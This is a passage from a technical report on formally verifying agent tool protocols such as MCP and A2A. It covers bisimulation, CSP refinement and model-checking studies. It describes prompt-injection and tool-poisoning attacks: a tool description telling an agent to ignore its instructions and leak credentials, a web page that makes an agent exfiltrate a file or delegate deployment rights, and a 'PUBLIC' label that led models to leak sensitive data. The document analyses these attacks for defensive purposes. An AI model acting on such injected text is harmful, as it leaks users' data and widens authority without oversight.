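- if p performs a visible action *a* and becomes p′, then q can perform *a*, with any number of silent steps before and after it, and become some q′ with p′ ℬ q′.

The same two conditions hold with p and q exchanged. The symbol for this relation is ≈. A checker can compute it by adding these longer moves to the LTS as single steps and then running partition refinement as before.

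The server with the log entry passes, because the old server matches the τ by staying where it is. A silent step that decides something still counts, though. Take a server that accepts the call and then makes up its mind:

```
Decide = call?.(τ.ok!.0 + τ.fail!.0)
```

`Decide` is not weakly bisimilar to `Late`, because after one of its silent steps `Decide` can only send `fail!`, while `Late` can still send either reply.

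Weak bisimilarity thus preserves the visible traces and, at each point, which visible actions the process can still reach, but not the number of silent steps. Many tools use a slightly stricter relation, branching bisimilarity, which also depends on the states a process passes through on the way. Groote and de Vink recall that their group once thought the two relations agreed on all practical systems, until the two relations turned out to differ slightly on Peterson's algorithm, a classic way for two processes to share a resource.

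### A server that retries forever

Weak bisimilarity also ignores whether the silent steps ever end. Suppose the new server retries a database query until it succeeds:

```
Retry = call?.Loop
Loop  = τ.Loop + ok!.0
```

`Retry` is weakly bisimilar to `call?.ok!.0`. Each τ returns `Loop` to the same state, and the simpler server matches it by doing nothing. But `Retry` can loop forever without replying. Treating the two as equal means assuming that the retries eventually stop, which is reasonable for a congested network but not for a deleted database.

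A process that only loops silently is weakly bisimilar to `0`, so weak bisimilarity cannot distinguish livelock from deadlock. *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity* (Luttik, 2020) surveys a stricter relation that can. If p can run silently forever through states that all match q, then q must be able to take at least one silent step to a state that matches one of them. Applying this condition repeatedly gives q an endless silent run too.

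Endless retries do occur in careful designs. Groote and de Vink tried to verify a protocol from Andrew Tanenbaum's computer networks textbook, in which two sides exchange numbered messages and resend any that are not acknowledged. One command stopped a timer too early. If the network then lost an acknowledgement at the wrong moment, one side would resend its data forever, unless traffic in the other direction carried a new acknowledgement. Tanenbaum replied that the fault could not be important, since nobody had noticed it in a decade of implementations, but later editions corrected it. A proof that a repaired version behaves like a simple queue appeared 14 years after the work began.

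Weak bisimilarity would probably have exposed that fault, because a queue with room can always accept more data, and the stuck protocol cannot reach a state where it does so by silent steps alone. Weak bisimilarity misses a loop only when the process can always leave it, as in `Loop`. *Verifying Correctness of Shared Channels in a Cooperatively Scheduled Process-Oriented Language* (Pedersen and Chalmers, 2025) describes a case that looks more like `Loop`. The language, ProcessJ, kept ready and unready processes in one queue. Checking with FDR showed that a scheduler could keep removing and reinserting unready processes without ever running anything.

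### Why the relation must survive composition

Showing that two servers are equivalent in isolation is of little use if they stop being equivalent once they have clients. A relation ≅ is a congruence if P ≅ Q implies C[P] ≅ C[Q] for every context C, where a context is a larger process with a gap that P or Q can fill. If the equivalence is a congruence, the team can compare just the two small servers and conclude that replacing one with the other gives an equivalent system.

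Strong bisimilarity is a congruence for CCS. Weak bisimilarity is one for parallel composition and restriction, but not for choice. The standard counterexample, which appears in *Rooted Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity is a Congruence* (2018), uses `0` and `τ.0`. Both do nothing visible, so they are weakly bisimilar. Now offer a cancel button beside each:

```
cancel?.0 + 0
cancel?.0 + τ.0
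```

The process on the upper line always accepts a cancellation, but the one on the lower line can take its silent step and discard the button. Adding a root condition repairs the relation by requiring that an initial silent step be matched by at least one silent step. Nestmann's version of CCS avoids the problem by requiring every branch of a choice to begin with an action, so the gap in a context is never directly beside a `+`.

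A tool server normally runs in parallel with its clients, so when a team swaps one server for another, it matters little that the choice operator does not preserve equivalence. It matters if the model contains a process that chooses between two servers, because one of them might start with a silent step that removes the other as an option.

Luttik shows that parallel composition does not preserve a different group of relations, those that are sensitive to endless loops but still equate a process that only loops with one that has stopped. A working process running beside a stopped one is the only one that can move, but beside a looping one it may never move, because the loop can take every step. The relation therefore distinguishes the combined systems even though it equates their parts. Divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity does not have this defect.

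### Checking only one direction

Equivalence is often more than the team needs. If the old server sometimes failed and the new one always succeeds, they are not equivalent under any relation described so far, but no client that coped with the old server will have trouble with the new one. Groote and de Vink also found equivalence awkward in practice, because it is hard to write a specification that behaves exactly like an implementation. (They add that looser relations didn't really solve this for them, and their tools now mostly check logical formulas.)

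CSP has a one-way test based on refusals. A failure of a process is a pair (*s*, *X*), meaning that after the trace *s* the process can be in a stable state, one with no silent step available, in which it refuses every event in the set *X*. *A refinement checking based strategy for component-based systems evolution* (Dihego, Sampaio and Oliveira, 2020) uses this model to decide when one component can replace another.

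After ⟨call⟩, `Late` can refuse another `call` but cannot refuse `ok` or `fail`. `Early` can refuse {call, ok} or {call, fail}, depending on its decision, but never both replies at once. Every failure of `Late` is therefore a failure of `Early`, but `Early` has failures that `Late` lacks. A new server refines the old one if it adds no traces and no failures, and a client that could not get stuck with the old server then cannot get stuck with the new one. So `Late` can replace `Early`, but not the reverse.

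The direction depends on an accurate model of the old server. Suppose the new server is `call -> ok -> STOP`, which never fails. If the modeller had written the old server as `Late`, the check would reject the new one, because `Late` always accepts `fail` when the client chooses it. The check passes with `Early` as the old server.

Failures equivalence also treats `Early` and `Decide` as equal. They are not weakly bisimilar, because `Decide` has a state after the call in which its choice is still open, but a client waiting for a reply cannot detect whether the server chose before or after accepting the call. Weak bisimilarity is therefore stricter than replacement requires in this case.

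Stable failures have a gap of their own. A server that accepts a call and then loops silently forever has no stable state after the call, so it has no failures there and passes the test. CSP therefore also records divergences, the traces after which a process can run silently forever. In the definition given by *A Branching Time Model of CSP* (2017), P refines Q in the failures-divergences model if

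F(P) ⊆ F(Q) and D(P) ⊆ D(Q),

where F is the set of failures and D the set of divergences. The table shows how several candidates fare as replacements for `Early`:

| New server | Traces | Weakly bisimilar | Stable failures | Failures and divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Early` with a silent pause before each reply | passes | yes | passes | passes |
| Always replies `ok` | passes | no | passes | passes |
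| Never accepts a call | passes | no | fails | fails |
| `Early`, but sometimes accepts a call and stops | passes | no | fails | fails |
| Accepts a call and loops forever | passes | no | passes | fails |
| `Early`, but may retry silently any number of times before it replies | passes | yes | passes | fails |

In FDR the strictest of these checks is `assert Early [FD= New`. It rejects any server that could retry forever, even one that almost certainly wouldn't. A limit on the retries solves this:

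```
Try(0) = fail -> STOP
Try(n) = ok -> STOP |~| Try(n-1)
New    = call -> Try(3)
```

`New` passes, since it always replies in the end and `Early` could have given either reply.

Before relying on the result, the team should also check the old server for divergence. The failures-divergences model assumes that anything may happen after a divergence, so if the old server could diverge after a call, the check would accept any behaviour from the new one after that call. A checker finds divergence by looking for a reachable cycle of silent steps, which takes time proportional to the size of the state graph. *A Static Analysis Framework for Livelock Freedom in CSP* (2013) describes a test of the program text that needs much less computation but can raise false alarms, and recommends trying it first.

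If each component is replaced by one that refines it, the whole system still refines its specification S. *Vérification d'assemblages de composants logiciels* (2012), a French thesis on assembling software components, states that if S ⊑ P ∥ Q, P ⊑ P′ and Q ⊑ Q′, then S ⊑ P′ ∥ Q′. A team that has already checked its agents against S with the old server Q needs only the small check Q ⊑ Q′ to switch to the new server Q′.

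That covers a server with the same tools or fewer. A new version usually has more tools, so it has traces that the old one lacked. Hiding the new events works only if the old version did not use them. Dihego and colleagues give the example of a television remote control whose new model adds brightness and contrast, which the user adjusts with the up and down buttons that already control volume. Hiding those buttons would hide the volume control as well. Their relation, convergence, allows the new component to accept an input that the old one did not accept at that point, followed by a finite number of further new events, as long as it then offers what the old component offered. They check this with FDR. The same problem arises if a deployment server adds a preview tool and reports its results with the existing `ok`.

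Refinement also depends on the resources in the model. Pedersen and Chalmers could show that ProcessJ's shared channels and their specification refine each other only when there were at least as many schedulers as processes. A new tool server may pass the refinement check and still behave differently if it has four workers and the old one had forty.

### Schlapbach's claim about MCP

The largest replacement would be of one protocol by another. Schlapbach claims to have proved that MCP is bisimilar to Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), a research framework in which a dialogue assistant reads a service's description at run time and can then use the service without extra training. An SGD description lists intents (things a user may want done) and slots (the details each intent needs). If the claim held, results about dialogue systems would also apply to tool-using agents.

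He writes an intent as Intent⟨n, d, R, O, t⟩: a name, a description in plain language, the required slots, the optional slots, and a flag *t* for intents that change something. Two rules govern its use. If *params* contains a value for every slot in R,

Intent⟨n, d, R, O, t⟩ —invoke(n, params)→ Execute⟨n, params⟩.

If a required slot is missing, the same action leads to an error state that lists the missing slots. Another rule lets a dialogue collect a slot's value through a visible `collect` step.

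On the MCP side, a tool is Tool⟨n, d, schema⟩. A call to it first goes through the silent validation step described earlier, which ends in execution or an error. The mapping between the protocols is

Φ(Intent⟨n, d, R, O, t⟩) = Tool⟨n, d, schema(R, O)⟩,

and the theorem is that every SGD process S satisfies S ~ Φ(S), with an invocation and a call counting as the same action.

The proof does not appear to hold. The check below is not in Schlapbach's paper, but it uses only his definitions. Take an intent `deploy` with two required slots, `version` and `target`, where `target` may be `staging` or `live`. Suppose an agent invokes it with version 7 and the target `live`:

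1. The SGD intent has both slots, so it moves to Execute in one step.
2. The MCP tool accepts the call and moves to a state whose next step is the silent validation.
3. For the strong relation to hold, these two states must match. The MCP state takes its τ, and Execute has no τ with which to answer.

Schlapbach defines the strong relation, so this single valid call breaks it. Using the weak relation instead would fix this step, because Execute could then match the validation by staying in its current state.

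Now suppose the agent invokes `deploy` with version 7 and the target `test`:

| | SGD | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Intent | Tool |
| After the call | Execute, because both required slots have a value | about to validate |
| After the silent step | still Execute | Error, because `test` is not in the schema's list of values |

One side is about to run the deployment and the other can only report an error. Ignoring silent steps doesn't remove this difference, so the weak relation appears to fail as well. The failure depends on a dialogue system filling a slot with a value outside its list. The SGD rule doesn't forbid this, and a language model can easily produce such a value.

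The mapping Φ also fails to handle two cases that a theorem about every SGD process must cover. It has no clause for the step that collects a slot, and it maps Execute to a term called ToolCall, for which the MCP rules define no steps.

A smaller result seems provable for a single invocation under weak bisimilarity, if the SGD rule also requires each value to fit its slot. An intent then matches its tool, and Execute matches the MCP tool both before and after a successful validation. This shows little more than that both protocols check the arguments and then run something.

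The mapping also drops *t*, so two intents that differ only in whether they need a person's approval become the same tool. A correct bisimulation proof would not reveal this loss, because the SGD rule for invocation also ignores *t* and leads straight to Execute whether or not anybody has approved. Bisimulation compares actions, so it can detect the loss of an approval requirement only if the model represents approval as an action.

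### The missing metadata and MCP+

Schlapbach himself proves that the mapping cannot be reversed without losing information, and this part of the paper holds up better. From what is missing he derives an extended protocol, MCP+, in which each tool carries five more fields:

| Field | Content | What a modeller could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `side_effects` | read, write, delete or none | Decide which events need permission |
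| `requires_approval` | true or false | Add an approval step before execution |
| `failure_modes` | Types of error, each with a recovery strategy | Check that clients handle every reply |
| `summary` | A short description for choosing a tool | Nothing directly, as it saves tokens |
| `dependencies` | Tools that must run earlier, supply input or exclude each other | Write properties about the order of calls |

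With a list of failure modes, a checker could have settled the question at the start of this section by comparing the list with the replies that the client accepts. Dependencies between tools also matter in large systems. Schlapbach's companion paper, *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026), draws on a system of more than ten agents with over 1,000 such dependencies.

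His claim that MCP has no way to declare side effects needs a qualification, because a server can attach optional hints to a tool, for example that it is read-only or destructive. But a client should not trust these hints unless it trusts the server, so a gate cannot rely on them.

MCP+ can hold everything in an SGD intent, but the two are not equivalent. The paper claims that they are, with mappings in both directions that undo each other. An intent converted to an MCP+ tool and back is unchanged, as long as the schema records which slots are required. But a tool converted to an intent and back can lose information. A tool marked `delete` becomes an intent with *t* true, which converts back to a tool marked `write`, and a tool marked `none` comes back as `read`. Failure modes and dependencies are lost because none of an intent's five parts can store a list of errors or of other tools.

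The approval step causes another mismatch. In MCP+, a tool that writes or deletes must receive an approval before it can execute. Schlapbach uses this requirement to prove that approval always comes first. The corresponding SGD intent has no such step, and because approval is visible, the two are not even weakly bisimilar. Adding the step to the SGD rules would fix this, but the model would still have no event for withdrawing an approval, so it could not show the race between withdrawal and deployment.

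Schlapbach calls his five design principles both necessary and sufficient, but in his proof he exempts the one about summaries, which affects only efficiency. That principle requires a summary to be less than a tenth as long as the full description, yet his example pairs a 6-token summary with a 38-token description.

His process for a tool with declared failures has a fault that recalls `Early` and `Late`. As printed, after a call it runs three processes in parallel, one that sends a success and two that send different errors, so a single call could produce all three messages. The parallel operator should be a choice, and each branch should begin with a silent step, as in `Decide`, because the server decides the outcome.

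The theorem about dependencies requires that only tool A can send on the channel where tool B waits for A's identifier. Otherwise, B could run before A. The encoding leaves this condition out. A language model that copies identifiers between calls might invent one, so the server behind B has to check that A issued it.

### Does an inert description prevent tool poisoning?

In a tool poisoning attack, a malicious server hides instructions in a tool's description. Schlapbach's example is an innocent-looking search tool whose description contains instructions to ignore the agent's earlier instructions and leak credentials. He claims that a type system rules this out. Descriptions have type String, which the agent can only display, and `execute` accepts only values of type Code. `execute(description)` is therefore a type error, and he concludes that no tool can inject instructions into the agent's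 reasoning.

The attack works even though the type system establishes that the host never runs a description as a program. The language model reads the sentence about credentials in its list of tools and may then produce an ordinary request, such as a call to an email tool with the credentials as the message. Every argument of that call has the right type. The type system doesn't describe how the model gets from the text it reads to the call it requests, and the attack takes place entirely within that step.

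Descriptions also could not be inert in the sense the theorem needs. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), the language model in MCP interprets the tool descriptions and selects the calls, and nobody can verify what a tool means from the protocol alone. Schlapbach's own principles require the summary to help the agent select a tool and the description to help it make the call, and neither can do so without influencing the agent.

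The property claimed in the theorem is a form of noninterference, so testing it means comparing runs with different descriptions, which types for strings and code do not do. Schlapbach nearly concedes this in his section on future work, where he writes that the result assumes descriptions "fully controlled by the server" and that a richer threat model would need types that track information flow. But the assumption doesn't make the theorem hold, because in his definition of the attack the malicious tool supplies the description.

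The earlier argument for using restriction to keep a deployment credential inside the gate is one of his security results, and it is sound and useful.

Schlapbach acknowledges several limits. His proofs are done on paper, and he suggests redoing them in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL or Coq, partly to expose any remaining gaps. The mapping from `delete` to `write` is the kind of error a proof assistant would catch at once. His model treats tool descriptions as fixed, although real servers change them while running. It also has no probabilities, although a language model may choose different tools for the same prompt. The model covers only one agent and one server, and he leaves deadlock freedom and exclusive use of resources among several agents to future work.

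## Checking published protocols from their specifications

Schlapbach wrote his rules for MCP by hand, so a reader who doubts one has to search the specification for the sentence behind it. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* describes AgentThread, a framework that Shenghan Zheng and four colleagues built in 2026. It links each action and invariant in its TLA+ models to a sentence in the protocol's documents, or marks it as having none.

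They applied it to five protocols. Besides MCP and A2A, these were the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives agents verifiable identities, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), and the Agent Client Protocol (ACP-Client), which connects code editors to coding agents.

### One clause, from prose to a test

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools lists security duties. Servers must "sanitize tool outputs", and clients should validate results before passing them to the language model. In 2025, the security company Snyk described an attack that can happen when these duties are neglected. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and one MCP server fetches it. The host adds the page's text, including a hidden instruction, to the model's context. The model then uses a second server to read a local file, and the first server to send the contents to the attacker.

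AgentThread starts with specifications, schemas, examples, and software development kits (SDKs) that people have collected. If these disagree, it gives priority to the specification's text, then the schemas, then the SDK code, and then the examples. Conflicts that this order can't settle go into the model as ambiguities, and the checker tries each reading.

A partly automated step then splits the text into clauses and records whom each one applies to and how strongly: must, should, may, or not specified. For example, servers "must" sanitise and clients "should" validate. A validator rejects any record whose source text does not appear in the document. MCP's documents yielded 37 clauses.

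The next step records transitions and properties. In one transition, the host calls a file tool while text from an earlier tool result is in the model's context. This transition's force is "not specified" because MCP has no rule on whether one tool's output may lead to a call to another. The relevant property, content integrity, requires that text from a tool never becomes part of what controls the agent. It counts as mandatory because of the duty to sanitise.

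A compiler turns these records into TLA+. The following sketch shows the principle but is much simpler than AgentThread's own models. At the start, `result` is `"none"` and `control` is `"user"`.

```
PoisonResult ==                      \* adversary
  /\ result = "none"
  /\ result' = "instruction"
  /\ control' = control

AddToContext ==                      \* protocol
  /\ result # "none"
  /\ control' = IF result = "instruction" THEN "tool" ELSE control
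  /\ result' = "none"

ContentIntegrity == control = "user"
```

The comments matter because AgentThread labels every action as the protocol's, the adversary's or the environment's (a token expiring, for example), so a reader of a counterexample can see whether the violation can happen without an attacker.

TLC stops at the first violation it finds, so AgentThread runs it once for each invariant. In the sketch, the counterexample to `ContentIntegrity` has two steps, `PoisonResult` and `AddToContext`.

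Finally, a hand-written adapter translates each action in the counterexample into a call to the real SDK, and a program tests the invariant after every call. Zheng and colleagues sent five texts with injected instructions through the MCP SDK, and all five came out unchanged. They also tested three of MCP's official reference servers. The web-fetching server passed on all five of its injections, and the SQLite and Git servers each passed on all three of theirs.

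Some counterexamples come from a faulty model or an ambiguous sentence, and AgentThread has a category for each. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many counterexamples they put in either category. Their classification of the MCP result is also questionable. They list it as a failure of both the specification and the software, but by their own definitions, behaviour that the specification forbids and the software allows is a failure of the software alone. The model fails because it has no sanitising step. If it had a perfect one, no instruction would reach `AddToContext`.

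### Must, should and silence

Zheng and colleagues count only the failure of a "must" clause as non-conformance. They treat a failed "should" as a recommendation gap, because internet standards allow exceptions to "should" for a good reason. They treat a failed check with no clause behind it as a design gap, because software cannot violate a requirement that the specification does not contain.

For example, TLC found that an MCP session can close while its credential remains valid, even with no attacker involved. This is a recommendation gap, because MCP recommends limits on a token's lifetime but doesn't require them. In A2A, TLC found that an agent can pass on a capability beyond what it was originally granted. This is a design gap, because A2A's specification sets no limits on delegation. *AgentRFC* recommends reporting a missing rule as a feature request and a broken "must" as a compliance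 issue.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, states that the MCP specification defines no normative security requirements. The specification's requirement to sanitise is a counterexample, though it is hard to apply. The page on tools doesn't define sanitising, and a server that fetches web pages has no reliable way to tell a hidden instruction from an ordinary sentence. In the tests, servers passed on injected instructions unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with any reading of the requirement, but without a definition no test could show that a server complies.

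The clause also applies to servers, so a developer could argue that the SDK can leave sanitising to whoever builds a server with it. The tests of the reference servers are better evidence of non-conformance, because the clause applies to those servers directly.

### The results for single protocols

Zheng and colleagues ran 11 checks on each of the five protocols, 55 combinations in all. They report 35 findings. Tests confirmed 12 of these, and the other 23 exist only at the level of the specification or model. Of the remaining 20 combinations, 10 passed and 10 did not apply.

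| Protocol | Passed | Found in specification or model only | Also confirmed by tests | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| A2A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| ANP | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| ACP | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| ACP-Client | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Every protocol failed the checks for consent, audit records, safe defaults, and credential handling. Zheng and colleagues consider the most severe failure to be in ACP-Client, which does not restrict where an agent can write files. An agent that follows instructions in an untrusted repository could therefore change files outside the project, such as the list of keys that can be used to log in to the machine.

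The 80 implementation tests comprise 64 tests of the five SDKs, nine of combined protocols and seven of the MCP reference servers. Some ran the software, and others inspected its code to confirm that a mechanism was missing. The 80 tests do not represent 80 separate failures, and a few results were favourable. For instance, the model showed a fault in how MCP handles unauthorised requests, but the HTTP layer in the real SDK compensated for it.

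The totals do not fully agree. A separate summary of the tests marks eight more of the 55 combinations as confirmed, two for ANP and six for ACP-Client, so the count of 12 confirmed combinations may be too low. The main results list one of the six, capability attestation, as not applicable. TLC found violations of only 24 single-protocol invariants, which leaves 11 of the 35 findings without a violated invariant of their own. These 11 may come from reading the clauses, because extraction alone can reveal a missing requirement. If so, model checking did not contribute to them.

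### How a web page can widen an agent's authority

AgentThread also combines the models of two protocols. It adds a bridge component that carries information from one protocol to the other, and new invariants that must hold across the bridge.

Suppose a coordinating agent K is allowed to read a repository and to deploy. It has given only the right to read to a helper H, which another company runs. K's host uses MCP for tools and A2A for delegation, so the host is the bridge between the two protocols.

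1. K fetches a web page through an MCP server. The page contains the sentence "The helper needs deployment rights for this task."
2. The host adds the text to K's context, which K's language model also uses to decide what to delegate.
3. K sends H a new task over A2A, and the right to deploy with it.

Every message is well formed. MCP covers the call and its result, and A2A does not limit what K may delegate. K also obeys the earlier rule that an agent may pass on only authority it has. The only rule that would prevent this is the duty to sanitise, and a person reading the page might see nothing wrong with the sentence that states it.

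*AgentRFC* gives the invariant for this case in words. In TLA+ it could read:

```
NoLeakage ==
  bridge_compromised =>
    \A h \in Agents : caps[h] \subseteq original_caps[h]
```

The condition before the arrow is necessary because delegation often gives an agent new rights. Step 2 makes the condition true. After step 3, H can deploy, which was not among its original capabilities, so the invariant fails.

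TLC found a trace of this kind in the combined model of MCP and A2A. The check also showed that nobody would have a complete record of what happened. An MCP log would contain an ordinary fetch and an A2A log would contain an ordinary task, but neither would show that one led to the other.

A2A also failed the delegation check by itself, so Zheng and colleagues' description of such failures as emerging only from composition is a little too strong here. But A2A's failure by itself needed a malicious agent inside its network. In the combined model, every agent can be honest, and the attacker only has to publish a web page.

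It is also not obvious who is responsible for preventing the attack. According to Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, an MCP application enforces its policy in the host, and a person's approval of each call is often the only defence. That approval covers tool calls, but the harmful step here is a delegation. Zheng and colleagues compiled 35 records of who is responsible for which control. Only one security control, ANP's identity check, was both assigned to an owner in the specification and enforced in the SDK. No protocol was responsible for the bridge.

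### Which combinations were tested on real software

Across eight pairs of protocols, TLC found counterexamples to 30 of 43 security obligations:

| Pair | Obligations | Counterexamples | Tested on real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | No |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | Yes, in four tests |
| MCP and ACP-Client | 6 | 4 | One injection test, plus four inspections of code and types |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | No |
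| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | No |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | No |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | No |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | No |

Twenty-one of the 30 counterexamples, including all seven for MCP and A2A, have been shown only in a model. Zheng and colleagues say they could not replay these because the protocol pairs involved had no production bridge. The evidence is strongest for chained MCP servers, where one server passes requests to another and the client trusts a server it never chose.

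The failure rate of 30 in 43 is also hard to interpret because only 31 of the obligations test whether an attack can cross the bridge. The other 12 are controls, such as a check that the bridge does not invent credentials. If all the controls held, which is consistent with the totals, 30 of the 31 attacks succeeded in the models.

One experiment has since put real language models between the two protocols. Mahapatra (2026), in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, had four models read a customer record through MCP and then either send a message to a remote A2A agent or stop. The record began with a confidential label, no label, or "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", and was otherwise the same. The host's policy forbade sending sensitive content without authorisation. The table gives the number of trials, out of 40, in which the message contained at least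 one of six sensitive values word for word:

| Model | Confidential | No label | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label was part of the tool's result, so anyone able to edit the record could have added it. For at least some models, text from an MCP tool affects what an agent sends over A2A. Mahapatra used only ten invented records and one policy, and presents the result as an association in a single configuration.

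In a second experiment, which went in the opposite direction, a remote agent claimed that somebody had already approved an action. No model asked for a tool that would change anything in 319 trials. Mahapatra doesn't take this as evidence that the models resisted the claim, because the task may have given them too little reason to act. Neither experiment tested whether injected text makes an agent delegate more authority.

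### How much the models leave out

AgentThread limited TLC to runs of about a dozen operations with very few participants. For MCP, the limits were three sessions, three tools and eight messages. Searches this small, like Khan's, can show that a fault exists but can't rule one out, so the ten passes and the 13 obligations that held are much weaker evidence than the counterexamples.

The invariants are a bigger concern because the researchers chose them. If a specification doesn't cover a subject, the model allows almost any behavior there, so an invariant about that subject is nearly certain to fail. *AgentRFC* defines complete auditing as having at least as many audit records as messages in every reachable state. A protocol that doesn't require logging will fail this invariant, which is predictable without running TLC. Even a protocol that logs each message immediately after sending it would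 fail if the model treated sending and logging as separate steps.

The wording of a check can also reverse the result. AgentThread passes A2A on capability attestation, defined as whether an agent's list of capabilities provably comes from that agent. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) counts attestation among A2A's weaknesses, because a signature shows who published an Agent Card but not whether the agent can do what the card claims. An agent could advertise a false skill, receive confidential data for the task, and return made-up results without breaking any rule.

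Extraction can also introduce errors, and model checking can then miss an attack because a transition is missing or report an impossible attack because a transition was invented. AgentThread's validators check that a quoted sentence exists, but not that the record captures its meaning, and Zheng and colleagues give no error rate. Lotfi and colleagues measured theirs by using language models to extract state machines from specifications and comparing them with a benchmark of 14 older protocols, such as TCP, whose state machines people had already validated. Their method found 104 of 108 states and 210 of 297 transitions. Averaged over the protocols, only 32% of the transitions it produced were in the benchmark, partly because it extracts more detail than the benchmark's diagrams contain.

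The two models of A2A differ greatly in detail. AgentThread's model has 17 clauses and six transition records, while Lotfi and colleagues extracted 929 statements and built a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. The numbers aren't directly comparable because one AgentThread record can stand for many concrete steps, but six records cannot cover much of a protocol with streaming, notifications and interrupted tasks.

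Lotfi and colleagues also make the stricter assumption that every participant follows every "must" and "should" and turns on every optional safeguard, so nobody can dismiss a finding as a failure to follow advice. A language model searched the machine for weaknesses and proposed 17. An automated review kept 16, of which three of the researchers accepted 11, rejected four because existing rules already prevented them, and found one to be a duplicate. The reported F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision and recall, rests on the unverifiable assumption that the search missed nothing.

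The state machine does seem to have helped. When Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, all nine attacks it proposed failed the same review.

One of the 11 accepted weaknesses affects any chain of delegation. A user gives a task to one agent, which passes it to a second, which passes it to a third. The third needs a credential and sends back a request for authorisation. A2A identifies only the immediate caller, so when the request reaches the user, it appears to come from the first agent. If the second agent is malicious, it can keep the credential the user supplies and reuse it. Lotfi and colleagues modelled this in TLA+ and found a counterexample even with A2A's existing protections. When they added a verifiable record of who started the chain, the counterexample disappeared.

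### The earlier study, newer versions and replies from maintainers

*AgentRFC* appeared in March 2026, three months before the AgentThread study, and is better understood as an earlier version of that work than as independent confirmation. Its two authors are also listed first on the AgentThread study, and it uses the same method and nearly the same 11 checks. It reports 33 violations, 42 tests, and failures of 20 of 21 invariants in five combined models. Adding its 33 violations to AgentThread's 35 would count many of them twice.

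The two studies describe ANP differently, which shows how much the results depend on the documents collected at the start. *AgentRFC* calls it the Agent Negotiation Protocol and describes a white paper with a minimal message format and vague rules for closing a session. In *AgentThread*, it is the Agent Network Protocol, which has the strongest built-in security of the five protocols and passes the checks on both message format and session closing.

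Both studies also predate the current revision of MCP. AgentThread tested MCP SDK 1.26.0 and A2A SDK 0.3.25, whereas Mahapatra was already using MCP SDK 2.0.0 in August. The current revision has no sessions, so the finding about credentials that outlive a session no longer applies in that form, although a token can still outlive its task.

Other findings probably still apply. Under the Model Context Protocol's current page on tools, servers still "must" sanitise outputs, while clients only "should" ask for confirmation and log tool use. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the revision moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. That makes it more urgent to settle who is responsible for a bridge.

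Neither *AgentRFC* nor Zheng and colleagues report a reply from any protocol's maintainers. Lotfi and colleagues told the A2A project about the loss of identity along a chain and about a flaw that lets a client who knows another client's context identifier add tasks to the other client's conversation and receive answers based on it. A2A's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is working with them on changes to the specification.

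## Keeping the model finite

The two-agent example has ten reachable states. A realistic team can have infinitely many, or more than any computer can store, and the modeller then has to shrink the model without hiding its faults. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives a checking method whose running time is proportional to the size of the state graph, so whether a check is feasible depends largely on the number of states.

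### What makes a model grow

If each of *n* agents has *k* local states, the team has up to *kⁿ* combinations. Messages, data, tools and permissions multiply that number further:

| What grows | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 agents with 4 positions each | 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion |
| Queues | 6 queues, each with up to 3 messages of 5 kinds | 156⁶, about 14 trillion |
| Content | One file of a kilobyte | 2⁸¹⁹², about 10²⁴⁶⁶ |
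| Tools | 12 tools, each free or held by one of 5 agents | 6¹², about 2.2 billion |
| Permissions | 3 kinds of right for 5 agents over 12 tools | 2¹⁸⁰, about 10⁵⁴ |

The figure for queues is the number of possible contents of one queue that holds up to three messages, 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156. If the queue could hold ten messages, there would be about 12 million possibilities. The last two rows have no upper limit if agents can discover new tools or create new agents.

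The reachable states can be far fewer. If all the agents take R first, as in the repaired design, only one works at a time while the others wait at the start. With *n* agents, that gives 3*n* + 1 reachable states, or 61 for twenty agents. The number grows very quickly when agents do many things at once.

*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) measures how the number of states grows with the number of voters in a model inspired by Estonian elections, in which a coercer tries to control how people vote. With three candidates, the model had 170 states for one voter, 13,000 for two, 1.0 million for three and 79 million for four. Each additional voter multiplied the number of states by about 77, and with five voters the checker ran out of memory.

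### States and orderings that add nothing

Suppose the team runs twenty copies of B. A state in which copy 3 holds D and copy 8 waits differs only in names from one in which copy 8 holds D and copy 3 waits. The checker can treat the two as one state by recording only how many copies are at each position. This symmetry reduction cuts the 1.1 trillion combinations to 1,771.

Symmetry reduction is sound if swapping two agents changes neither the rules of the model nor the property. Agents A and B are not interchangeable, because they take the tools in different orders. A rule that ranks the agents also breaks the symmetry. TLC relies on the modeller to declare which agents are interchangeable. It also warns against using symmetry reduction for liveness properties, where the reduction can miss errors.

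Partial-order reduction cuts the number of orderings the checker has to try. If agent A edits a draft in its own folder while agent B reads a web page, the result is the same whichever goes first, so the checker needs to try only one order. In the best case, two agents that take ten steps each pass through 21 states instead of 121. SPIN does this automatically, but TLC does not.

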